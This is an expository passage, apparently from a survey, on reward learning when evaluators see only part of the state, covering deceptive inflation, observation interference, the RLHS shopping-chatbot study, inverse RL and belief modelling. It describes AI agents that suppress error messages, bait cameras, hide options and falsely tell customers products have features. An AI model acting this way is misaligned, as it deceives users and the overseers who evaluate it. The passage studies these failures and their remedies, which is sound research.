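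In a second task, the agent may install NumPy, a mathematical library, and the log shows nothing if the installation succeeds. The reward is 5 for success and −1 for failure, which are equally likely. The agent can also produce a long "verbose" log that proves success, but this annoys the reader and lowers the reward by 1. Installing without the verbose log is therefore best, with an average reward of 2. If the evaluator believes an empty log means success with 90% probability, the agent learns not to install the library. If the evaluator puts that probability at 10%, the agent learns to produce the verbose log every time. So neither trust nor distrust is safe in itself, and the right amount of trust depends on what the agent does out of sight.

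### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues give names to these two failures. They first measure how far the evaluator is wrong about an episode in each direction:

$$E^+ = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}}).$$

$E^+$ is the overestimation error and $E^-$ the underestimation error. A bar over either one means its average over the episodes that a policy produces. Compared with some reference policy, a policy shows

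- *deceptive inflation* if its $\bar E^+$ and its $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher;
- *overjustification* if its $\bar E^-$ and its $J$ are both lower.

The first definition follows a philosophical account of deception as the systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, and it doesn't require intent. Suppressing error messages is an example. The verbose log is an example of overjustification. A doctoral student also overjustifies by spending the whole of an hour-long weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail. The adviser ends up better informed, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

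The theorem says that a bad policy trained in this way must show at least one of the two. Its conditions are that each state always produces the same observation, that the trained policy is the best by $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not by $J$, and that the policy it is compared with is the best by $J$ but not by $J_{\text{obs}}$. The proof is short. For every episode $E^+ - E^- = G_{\text{obs}} - G$, since one of the two errors is always zero. Averaging over episodes gives

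$$\bar E^+ - \bar E^- = J_{\text{obs}} - J.$$

Going from the truly best policy to the trained one raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ goes up. This difference equals $\bar E^+ - \bar E^-$, so it can go up only if $\bar E^+$ rises or $\bar E^-$ falls. If $\bar E^+$ rises, the policy shows deceptive inflation, because $J_{\text{obs}}$ has risen too. If $\bar E^-$ falls, it shows overjustification, because $J$ has fallen.

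The theorem is largely bookkeeping and doesn't predict how often training goes wrong, how much reward is lost, or which of the failures will occur. The earlier result, that comparisons train $J_{\text{obs}}$, is more substantial, but it rests on assumptions that Lang and colleagues call false in practice, such as that the evaluator computes expected totals. They argue that real evaluators are likely to cause problems at least as bad.

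The definitions can also produce odd labels. The survey in the reserve is noisy, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it, but the same arithmetic holds if the trainer rewards average approval. Baiting has an $\bar E^+$ of 0.41, compared with 0.06 for protecting, so it counts as deceptive inflation. Its $\bar E^-$ is 0.09, compared with 0.19 for protecting, so it also counts as overjustification, even though the bait gives nobody any information. The underestimation error falls only because a reserve that was rich anyway never gets a low report.

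Some failures involve no flattery. In one of the paper's examples, the best action looks the same as a terrible one, so the evaluator marks both down, and the trained policy is better than it looks but not the best available. In another, no pattern of answers from the evaluator would lead training to the best action. Two outcomes look identical, and the action that aims for the better one carries a small risk of a third, recognisable outcome. A reward based on appearances favours either the action that reliably leads to the worse of the two lookalikes or the third outcome. Similarly, no reward based on the camera report makes protection the single best of the manager's three actions.

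### What the answers reveal

In these examples, the developers also make a mistake by treating the evaluator as if she had seen everything. If they instead knew exactly what she would believe after each observation, could they infer what she values from her answers?

Not always. Let the reserve have three possible states: rich in native species, rich in introduced species, or poor. The cameras count species without regard to origin. After a high report the evaluator gives the three states probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and after a low report 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8:

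$$\mathbf{B} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.4 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If her rewards for the three states are $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, she values a high report at $0.4(r_1+r_2)+0.2r_3$ and a low one at $0.1(r_1+r_2)+0.8r_3$. Both values depend on $r_1$ and $r_2$ only through their sum.

| Evaluator | Native | Introduced | Poor | Value of a high report | Value of a low report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
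| Wants native species | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Wants introduced species | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Hates native species | −9 | 10 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

All three evaluators prefer the high report with probability 0.57 (for $\beta = 1$). A million more comparisons would give a more precise estimate of that probability but would not show which evaluator is answering. Not knowing which one it is matters little while no one can affect the mix of species, but it matters a great deal if the agent can replace native species with introduced ones.

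This can also happen when the beliefs are unequal. If the evaluator always thinks native species are three times as likely as introduced ones, the developers can subtract 1 from the reward in the native case and add 3 in the introduced case without changing any of her answers. One more observation that changes the ratio, such as a recording of bird calls, would in principle distinguish the original reward function from the altered one.

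Lang and colleagues prove the general version. A set of episode totals $\tilde G$ fits all the answers exactly when

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ meets two conditions. The evaluator's expectation of $G'$ must be zero after every observation sequence, and $G'$ must be a sum of rewards for single states. They call the set of all such $G'$ the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the answers determine the true totals up to a constant, and therefore the best policy.

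The second condition can solve the developers' problem, because what they learn about a state in one episode also applies in others. It removes all the ambiguity in the NumPy task but not in the CUDA task, where a successful installation leaves the same log with or without error suppression. The developers can therefore learn only an average of the two rewards from the answers. A reward function that assigns a huge value to success with suppression fits every answer, and an agent trained on it would suppress errors. Developers could therefore be right about the evaluator and still end up with the same bad behaviour.

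Noise alone is much less of a problem. In another example there are two states, with rewards of −1 and 2, and each observation indicates the right state two times in three. The evaluator's expected rewards are 0 and 1. A developer who knows how unreliable the observations are can calculate that the true difference is three times as large, and can recover it exactly with enough data. Even two states that look the same can be told apart if one of them usually lasts longer before something informative happens, because the length of the delay shifts the evaluator's beliefs.

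Lang and colleagues tested the correction, which takes the evaluator's beliefs into account when fitting the reward, in four versions of the installation tasks. It produced the best policy in three, whereas ordinary RLHF chose a suboptimal policy in all four. In one of the three successes, the evaluator's answers had left the reward ambiguous, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. The simulation supplied the evaluator's exact beliefs, which are hard to obtain in reality. Small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result if there is no ambiguity. But beliefs differ from person to person, and hardly anyone has a belief about the complete state of a complex environment. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the few features that matter to them.

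### When an assistant gains by blocking the view

So far the agent hides things because its reward is approval. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent sometimes has reason to hide things even when it wants exactly what the person wants. In an assistance game, a human and an AI assistant share one reward function, but only the human knows what it is. In the partially observable version, each also sees only part of the state.

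The installation example turns out differently when the assistant and the human share a reward. Suppose logging is off on a remote machine, and the assistant tries to install CUDA, which works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, she does best not to run it, and the reward is 0. With a log, she runs it only if the installation succeeded, and the average reward is 0.5. An assistant that maximizes the shared reward therefore switches logging on, and the human sees any errors.

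Emmons and colleagues define *observation interference* as an action that gives the human a less informative signal than some other action with the same effect on the world. One signal is less informative than another if someone could produce it from the other without knowing the state, for instance by deleting lines. They find three situations in which a perfectly aligned assistant interferes with the human's observations.

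The first reason for an assistant to interfere with what the human sees is that it knows something it can't tell her. Suppose she asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which of them work with her other software. It can only remove entries from the list. If four versions are available and one is compatible, a human choosing at random succeeds a quarter of the time with the full list and every time with the shortened one. The assistant has no need to interfere in this way if it can tell her which versions work, or if it has no private information. Whether removing entries counts as interference also depends partly on the definition, because a human who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that when interference is defined over whole policies, which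 takes this knowledge into account, at least one optimal pair of human and assistant policies involves no interference.

An assistant may also interfere with what a human sees to find out what she wants. Suppose she is choosing between two machines with ordinary processors and cares little which she gets. She cares much more about whether a machine is built for graphics cards, and the assistant will later have to make that choice for her. If it falsely labels one of the two as a graphics machine, her choice reveals whether she wants one. The assistant has no such incentive if it and the human can communicate freely. Few people would want this kind of help, and it counts as help only because the example's reward function puts no value on honesty.

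In the last case, a human who makes errors does better with less information. She must choose between two flags for a command. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which flag is better. The model assumes that people choose more reliably when the difference looks larger. With the summary, the human always expects a difference of 4, so she chooses correctly 98% of the time and gets an average reward of about 3.93. With the manual, her average is about 3.86, because she often chooses wrongly when the difference is only 1. The gain is small and depends on a particular formula for human error, which Emmons and colleagues have not tested on people.

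In another simulation, a human chose between five products, each with one quality that the human saw and one that the assistant might see. An assistant without private information lost reward with every product it hid. An assistant with more private information did better by hiding more products, but only up to a point, because hiding a product also discarded what the human knew about it. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products and in effect making the choice itself.

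Catching an assistant hiding something is therefore not enough to conclude that it seeks approval. But these results apply to an assistant that already maximises the human's true reward, and training on comparisons by evaluators with a partial view isn't guaranteed to produce one.

### Customers who can't see the product

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how large the gap between approval and value can become with language models. A chatbot advises a customer who wants, say, a television with 8K resolution and can choose from three products, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot sees every price and feature, while the customer sees at most the prices. After the conversation the customer buys one product or none and rates the service from 1 to 5.

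The true utility of the purchase doesn't depend on the rating. The utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the required feature. If the product has the feature, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a purchase at 500 when the cheapest suitable product costs 400 has a utility of 0.8.

Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, played the customer and compared pairs of conversations. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 of these comparisons for each kind of task and used them to train smaller models as chatbots. As training went on, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero, where customers would have done better on average to buy nothing. In one conversation, the trained chatbot said two of the three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. Satisfaction and true utility also diverged with a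 different chatbot model in tasks about restaurants and university courses.

This is deceptive inflation in a system that people could plausibly deploy, and Liang and colleagues say that, as far as they know, shopping chatbots do learn from ratings given on the spot. The evidence is weaker because the evaluator was a language model, which may be easier or harder to fool than a person. The customer was also less able to check claims than most real shoppers, who can often look up a television's resolution. Emmons and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues as further evidence that optimising for human feedback teaches language models to mislead people.

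### Giving evaluators more to see

The natural reply is that evaluators should look things up. If the problem comes from what they can't see, better tools should reduce it, and developers could keep training on evaluators' approval.

This works in the reserve, but slowly. Suppose the evaluator also gets the result of an independent inspection that the manager can't influence. She combines it with the camera evidence using Bayes' rule, but she still trusts the cameras and doesn't know about the bait.

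| Inspection | Average approval for baiting | Average approval for protecting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Right 80% of the time | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Right 90% of the time | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Always right | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Even the poorer inspection narrows the gap by more than half, but an agent trained on approval would still bait the cameras. If the evaluator relied on the 80% inspection alone, protecting would score higher than baiting, 0.59 to 0.50. So an evaluator can do better by using only a mediocre source that the agent can't manipulate than by also using a good source that the agent can manipulate.

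Liang and colleagues' remedy relies on this kind of independence. A customer who rates a conversation is predicting how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot's words shape that prediction, so the researchers postponed the rating. After the customer chose, a language model simulated the outcome, such as whether the television met the requirement, and the evaluator compared the conversations only after that. The simulation can be wrong, but its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by trying to distort it.

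With these later ratings, true utility rose throughout training and ended above zero, and satisfaction rose with it. The chatbot learned to admit that none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The gap shrank even when the evaluator learned only part of the outcome, and it shrank further when she learned all of it. Participants in an online study also got higher true utility from the chatbot trained on later ratings and were more satisfied with it. That chatbot improved on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, although its training had covered only shopping. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings got worse on the same test.

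This is good evidence that what evaluators can see makes a practical difference, and that developers can change what they see without inspecting everything. Lang and colleagues mention other ways to do this, such as combining a few expensive evaluations based on the full state with many cheap partial ones, or letting evaluators ask the AI what it knows. But the remedy in the shopping experiment relies on an outcome that settles the matter, such as a customer unpacking the television and finding out its resolution. If a farm trained an agent on its inspectors' ratings of calf welfare, the inspectors could wait for weight gain, injuries or illness before giving a rating. But no later outcome would show them the calf's feelings directly, and a simulator could show those feelings only if its makers had already decided which signs to trust.

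## Whether a reward on hidden states can be inferred from choices

A farmer who leaves a limping calf untreated may not mind that it is in pain, or may believe that it isn't. An observer can't tell which from the choice alone. When the calf's condition is hidden, the farmer's choice depends on both values and beliefs, so a farmer with a false belief can act exactly like one with different values.

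Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, and only one of the 990 hands Bob could hold would beat it, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and pays the winner. She may want the money and believe, based on the odds, that she has the better hand. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the one winning hand. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but each leads Alice to call when combined with the corresponding belief.

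### Beliefs and values as a product

A person who can't see the state compares actions by their expected reward, $\sum_s b(s)\,r(s,a)$, where $b(s)$ is the probability they assign to state $s$. Because each reward is multiplied by a probability, someone who is confident and has a little at stake can make the same choices as someone who is doubtful and has a lot at stake.

Suppose Anna and Tom are deciding whether to support a pesticide ban. Anna thinks there is a 0.5 chance that insects feel pain, and if they do, she values the ban at 2 for the suffering it would prevent. Tom puts the chance at 0.1 and the value at 10. The ban's expected benefit is 1 for both of them, so both support it if they value its drawbacks at less than 1.

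New evidence can lead Anna and Tom to choose differently. Suppose a study produces a result that is three times as likely if insects feel pain as if they don't. Anna's probability rises to 0.75 and Tom's to 0.25, so the ban is now worth 1.5 to Anna and 2.5 to Tom. If the ban's downsides total 1.8 in the same units, only Tom supports it.

This test works only because it assumes that the cost is the same whether or not insects feel pain. Clara has Tom's beliefs and also values the suffering at 10, but to her the ban costs 9 if insects feel pain and 1 if they don't. She will make the same decision as Anna after any evidence whatever. In general, suppose two people interpret evidence in the same way but start with different beliefs $b_0$ and $b_0'$ about a fact that never changes. If their rewards satisfy

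$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a)\,\frac{b_0(s)}{b_0'(s)},$$

every policy has the same expected total for both of them. Even a lifetime of choices can't show which of the two an observer is watching, unless the observer assumes something about their beliefs or their rewards.

### Any values at all

People also make mistakes, so an observer has to work out how a person chooses as well as what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the reward function and the *planner* $p$ turns a reward function into behaviour, with the person's biases and errors. The observer in their model knows the environment and the person's policy $\pi$, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. She only has to find the pair behind it, with $p(R) = \pi$.

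Every reward function fits the person's policy $\pi$, because for any $R$ there is a planner that ignores its input and always produces $\pi$. The result also covers people who can't see the state, since the model can treat the whole history as the state. More data would not help, because the observer already knows everything the person would do. By an earlier theorem of Everitt and others, if an assistant knows nothing more about the reward, then whatever policy it follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the highest regret possible.

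Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair. Consider a farmer who treats most of her sick calves but sometimes overlooks one. These explanations all fit:

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Healthy calves | Fairly well, with some typical human errors |
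| Indifferent | Nothing | By a fixed routine that ignores her goals |
| Perfect | To do exactly what she does | Always takes the best action |
| Perverse | To do anything except what she does | Always takes the worst action |
| Reversed | Sick calves | As in the sensible explanation, but she pursues the opposite of what she wants |

Any pair of a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ that fits the policy also determines it, because a short extra program can apply $p$ to $R$. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. The indifferent, perfect and perverse explanations require hardly anything beyond the policy, so they are among the simplest. The reversed explanation only requires changing the sign of the reward and having the planner change it back.

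Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for any programming language that can express such steps briefly. (In a contrived language, the correct explanation could be the shortest.) They conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the odd ones. Their main reason is that it must describe human error in great detail, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people disagree about what counts as rational, both between cultures and within them. The conjecture is plausible, but even if it is false, the sensible explanation would still have a reversed version of about the same length, so simplicity gives almost no reason to think that the farmer wants healthy calves.

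People nevertheless judge one another's values every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions and enough data will suffice. An observer could also examine how Alice decides. If she calculates odds from the cards, she probably wants the money, and if she studies Bob's behaviour, she may want him to win. But the observer would have to know what the variables in Alice's head stand for.

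### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

Steinhardt and Evans warned in a 2017 essay that a program with the wrong model of a person can infer the wrong values with high confidence. In one of their examples, a woman has nine days to write a tedious paper and writes it on the last day. A perfectly rational person would write it on the first day or never, since she would gain nothing by waiting. After six days, a program that assumes rational choice with some random errors assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she writes it, the program attributes her behaviour mostly to randomness and returns to roughly its original estimate.

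She may care a great deal but give extra weight to today's discomfort. If the discomfort of a day's work counts as 1 today but only 0.5 when it is a day away, she will keep putting the work off until no days are left. A program that allowed for this possibility never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

A model can also predict well and be badly wrong about values. Suppose someone does a boring job for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring jobs predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the person's plan could predict every day correctly, but a few small errors about the plan's details would make it less accurate than the first. Steinhardt and Evans point out that the first model would also predict that the person would continue with the boring job if a shortcut to the goal appeared.

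Some of Steinhardt and Evans's examples concern what counts as evidence of values. If a pilot hits an attacker by reflex, a program that learns from a video of the event has to treat the blow as either a choice or an involuntary movement. A long-term smoker might keep smoking even if a perfect treatment existed, perhaps because he is sure he would relapse. The theory that he values smoking then predicts his behaviour in a wide range of imagined situations, but Steinhardt and Evans still think an assistant shouldn't offer him cigarettes. If he refuses treatment because of a false belief about relapse, his refusal reveals little about what he wants, which weakens the objection that he evidently prefers to smoke. They mention proposals to rely on the choices people make after careful reflection, though turning these proposals into safe and practical algorithms remains difficult.

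Later mathematical work supports the warning. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* analyses how robust the standard models of human choice are to such errors. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. One response is to infer mistaken beliefs as well as goals. *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, for example, presents a way to infer people's beliefs about the dynamics of their environment from their behaviour.

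### An expert in a known POMDP

The strongest helpful assumption is that the observer knows exactly what the person believes. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, assume that the researcher has the complete POMDP except for its reward function, and that the expert acts optimally in it. The reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, $R(s,a) = \alpha \cdot \varphi(s,a)$, and the researcher has records of the expert's actions and observations. The algorithm then works as follows:

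1. Reconstruct the expert's belief at each step from the record by Bayes' rule.
2. Average the features over each belief, $\varphi(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,\varphi(s,a)$, and add them up to get the expert's expected discounted total for each feature.
3. Guess some weights and solve the POMDP for the best policy under them.
4. Compare that policy's feature totals with the expert's. Choose new weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by as much as possible, and return to step 3.

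When the rounds end, the algorithm returns the weights whose policy came closest to the expert's totals. This is Abbeel and Ng's method with beliefs in place of states. Solving the POMDPs in step 3 takes most of the computing time.

Choi and Kim also treat the case where the researcher has the expert's whole policy, written as a small machine that moves between actions according to what it observes. The expert's policy must be worth at least as much as any alternative at every belief the expert can reach. Each alternative gives a linear inequality that the reward must satisfy, but there are infinitely many alternatives, so the researcher has to select a finite number. In a small navigation problem, the simplest selection rule produced about $4.6 \times 10^{15}$ alternatives. A theorem from Kaelbling and colleagues' work on solving POMDPs reduced this to 3,260.

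They tested the methods on five standard problems with between 2 and 129 states, including the puzzle with two doors and a tiger. For that puzzle, the inferred reward can be adjusted, without affecting behaviour, so that listening is worth −1 and the tiger −100. The prize is then worth 5.68 instead of 10. Both rewards lead to the same policy, so the expert's behaviour in the puzzle couldn't reveal the error. The error would matter to an assistant that had to choose between giving the expert the prize and giving her something else worth 7.

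In the largest problem, a simulated rover looks for valuable rocks. When Choi and Kim gave the algorithm the expert's whole policy, it found a reward under which the expert was optimal, but the policy computed from that reward earned 13.4 less than the expert's 21.1 on the true reward. They suspect the shortfall came from the rule for choosing among the many rewards that fit. With 2,000 records of behaviour and 11 well-chosen features, three versions of the algorithm earned between 20.1 and 20.8. With 1,024 features, one for each combination of state and action, the same versions earned −26.4, 17.8 and 19.1, so well-chosen features evidently supply much of the information needed to recover the reward.

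The method also attributes every false belief to the expert's values. Suppose the agent at the doors hears one sound and must then either open the opposite door or walk away with nothing. The sound is right 85% of the time, but she thinks it is right 97% of the time. She opens the door because she expects a reward of $0.97 \times 10 - 0.03 \times 100 = 6.7$. A researcher who assumes she holds the correct belief of 0.85 can explain this choice only if her penalty for meeting the tiger is less than $0.85 \times 10/0.15$, or about 57. The true penalty is 100, so the researcher mistakes her overconfidence for a weaker aversion to the tiger.

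### Modelling the person who gives feedback

A person's mood can change their answers too. A customer who has already received three useless replies may rate a decent fourth one badly. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) models feedback as depending on such internal states, which the system observes only in part. The feedback can arrive during an interaction as well as at the end. The framework also covers ordinary reinforcement learning and reward machines.

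When feedback comes as scores, they prove limits on regret and on the amount of data required that are better than those from treating the whole history as the state. For comparisons, which are harder, they show that the obvious conversion into scores fails because regret per round does not shrink towards zero, and they give a conversion that works. Even with a good model of mood, someone has to decide whether a rating given in a bad mood shows what the customer values or distorts it.

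Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, model what the evaluator believes happened. They describe an earlier experiment in which people watching a simulated robot hand sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they gave the robot credit for the wrong behaviour. If the developers know what the evaluator believed, they can interpret her praise as praise for grasping the ball.

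Lang's earlier work with Foote and others had shown that even known beliefs can leave the reward ambiguous, and had suggested modelling beliefs about features instead of complete states. Lang and Forré develop that suggestion. Let $\lambda(\xi)$ be the list of how strongly each feature is present in a trajectory $\xi$, $\epsilon(o)$ how strongly the evaluator believes each is present after observing $o$, and $R$ how much she likes each one. Then

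$$G(\xi) = \lambda(\xi)\cdot R, \qquad G_{\mathcal O}(o) = \epsilon(o)\cdot R,$$

where $G$ is the true value and $G_{\mathcal O}$ is the score she gives. The two can differ even if she sees everything. An evaluator who has read every line of a long proof may still be wrong about whether it is correct.

For example, suppose an inspector cares about a calf's pain and its growth. One clip leads her to believe in pain of 1 and growth of 1, and she scores it −3. Another leads her to believe in no pain and growth of 1, and she scores it 1. A third procedure in fact causes pain of 2 and growth of 1, but the calf hides it. Since

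$$(2,1) = 2\,(1,1) - (0,1),$$

its true value is $2 \times (-3) - 1 = -7$, whatever score she would have given it. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when the scores determine the value of every possible trajectory. This holds if her beliefs can be combined in this way to produce every possible list of true features. If every clip led her to believe in equal amounts of pain and growth, the developers would learn only the sum of the two rewards.

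In practice, no one can write down the evaluator's list of features, so Lang and Forré ask when developers can use a different model instead. A different model works if it is complete and *covers* the true one. A model covers the true one if it can represent every value function and every pattern of scores that the true model allows. This holds if a linear formula translates the model's features into the evaluator's and is consistent with her beliefs about what she observes.

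Suppose the developers' model has features for limping, distress calls and growth, and the inspector's "pain" is the sum of the first two. Their model covers hers if its estimates of limping and distress calls always add up to the amount of pain she believes is present. But the model now has three unknown rewards, one for each feature, and her scores for two clips can't determine all three. A richer model is more likely to cover the evaluator's concepts, but it needs more varied observations to be complete.

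Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. They note that interpretability researchers already use linear maps to turn the internal numbers of language models into features that people can understand. The model would have to represent both what happened in a clip and what the evaluator would believe about it, including her mistakes. They describe the proposal as preliminary.

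When several rewards fit the feedback, most methods pick one and treat it as the truth. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) instead choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss across all the rewards that fit. They assume that the state is visible, but the rule can also be applied to the camera example, where the evaluator may want native species or introduced ones. She loses 1 if the agent fills the reserve with the wrong kind, and 0.5 in either case if it gives each kind half the reserve, so an agent following the rule splits the reserve. Lazzati and Metelli call the remaining worst-case loss, here 0.5, the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for the task.

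The result depends heavily on which rewards the designer counts as possible. If the evaluator might also value native species at −9 and introduced ones at 10, the rule gives 95% of the reserve to introduced species, because the potential loss under this reward is much larger. Lazzati and Metelli restrict rewards to the range from 0 to 1, which excludes this reward. Like a normative assumption, such a restriction has to come from outside the data.

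### Learning the hidden model as well

Choi and Kim's researcher starts with a correct POMDP. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a program that has to learn the POMDP from data and then infers the reward using the imperfect result. The data include actions and observations but not the hidden states. The program uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the hidden states under the current model and adjusting the model to fit those estimates. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that their version gets close to the true model if it starts near enough to it.

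The program then uses the learned model to compute a belief at each step of the trajectories people compared. It averages the reward features over each belief, sums these averages along each trajectory, and fits the feature weights to people's answers using the Bradley-Terry formula. So an error in the model causes errors in the beliefs, which distort the averaged features and the inferred reward.

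The bound on the final error has a separate part for each source:

- The sampling part comes from having too few comparisons, and disappears as people make more of them.
- The model part comes from beliefs computed with the wrong POMDP. More comparisons don't reduce it, but a better model does.
- The regularisation part comes from a correction that keeps the calculation well defined when the compared trajectories hardly differ in some feature. The correction introduces a bias of its own.

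This separation is useful in practice. If the learned model confuses calm calves with calves too ill to move, another million comparisons from inspectors won't fix the inferred reward.

An agent updates its belief at every step, so errors could build up without limit. To prevent this, Zolnouri and Cayci require the hidden state to "mix". In words, whatever state the world is in now, the probabilities for the next state must be similar enough that the past soon stops mattering. They measure this by two overlaps, each between 0 and 1. $\kappa_P$ is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities from any two states under the same action, and $\kappa_\Phi$ is the smallest overlap between the observation probabilities in any two states. The condition is

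$$\alpha = (1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi) < 1.$$

The average error in the belief is then at most $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the error that the wrong model can add in one step. This factor is 2 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 10 for $\alpha = 0.9$.

Informative observations make the condition harder to meet, because strong evidence interpreted with the wrong model can change the belief a lot. For the Sumatran tigers, $\kappa_P$ is about 0.06, since an extinct population stays extinct and a managed one usually survives the year. With a camera survey every year, $\kappa_\Phi$ is about 0.22 and $\alpha$ is a little over 3, far above the limit. For a hidden fact that never changes, such as whether insects can feel pain, $\kappa_P$ is zero and the condition can't hold. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method might still work in these cases, but the guarantee doesn't cover many of the lasting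 facts that people care about most.

The theory also assumes that people's answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the beliefs of the *true* model. It therefore allows for errors in the program's beliefs but not in the evaluator's. An inspector who mistakes a silent calf for a healthy one breaks this assumption, even if the program's model is perfect. Lang and Forré, by contrast, allow the evaluator to be wrong but require a model that captures how she is wrong.

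Zolnouri and Cayci ran synthetic experiments on belief stability, learning the POMDP, and learning rewards from distorted beliefs. They also extended the result on beliefs to neural network models, under further conditions.

### Where the states come from

The methods differ in how much the researcher has to supply, but none of them has much of a practical record yet.

| Method | Source of the hidden states or features | Tests |
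|---|---|---|
| Choi and Kim | The researcher lists the states and gives all their probabilities | Simulated experts in five problems with 2 to 129 states |
| Kausik and colleagues | The researcher includes the person's internal states in the model | Proofs, with no experiments announced in the abstract |
| Lang and Forré | The evaluator's own concepts, which a foundation model might cover | Worked examples |
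| Zolnouri and Cayci | The researcher fixes the states and features, and the program learns the probabilities | Synthetic experiments |

A researcher who supplies the list of states can settle a disputed question without noticing. If the states for a calf are "in pain" and "not in pain", an inspector who also objects to distress that the calf doesn't feel has no way to express this through her choices. The program will fit her answers as well as it can with those two states, and may conclude that she cares more about pain than she does.

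Zolnouri and Cayci point out that the states can be broad categories, such as a user's intentions, rather than complete descriptions. Designers of spoken dialogue systems have used such categories for years. Broad categories make the calculations manageable, but someone still has to choose them. Of the four proposals, only Lang and Forré's would take the categories from a model trained for other purposes. It works only if a linear formula can turn that model's features into the evaluator's concepts.

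## Whether a human concept can be located in another model

Lang and Forré hope to find an evaluator's concepts inside a large trained model, and Hibbard's agent has to match a description of John Smith to something in a model it learned by itself. Both proposals need a way to tell which part of the model, if any, represents what the person has in mind. This problem is easiest to study when both the person's model and the other model are written out in full.

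### Carrying a utility function into a new model

When an agent replaces its model, its goal may no longer refer to anything. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the agent can't compute its utility until someone specifies what counts as temperature in the new model.

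De Blanc's method works on models with a finite number of hidden states. Each model gives the probability of the next state after every action, and the probability of every sensor reading in each state. The method looks for a map $\phi$ that gives, for each state $s$ of the new model, a probability for each state $t$ of the old one. The old utility then carries over as an average:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_t \phi(t \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(t).$$

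A good map should let either model be used in place of the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts there what an action will do, and translates the result back with a second map, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the opposite direction, and the two models' predictions of sensor readings should also match. De Blanc measures the differences with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. He then adds up the differences and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

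He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The search started from random maps and improved them in small steps. The best result of ten runs was:

| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model |
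|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about 0.5 each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The right-hand end keeps its utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, which is the result we would want. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old cell 3, the new cell 4 would have utility 1 and the middle cell about 0.5.

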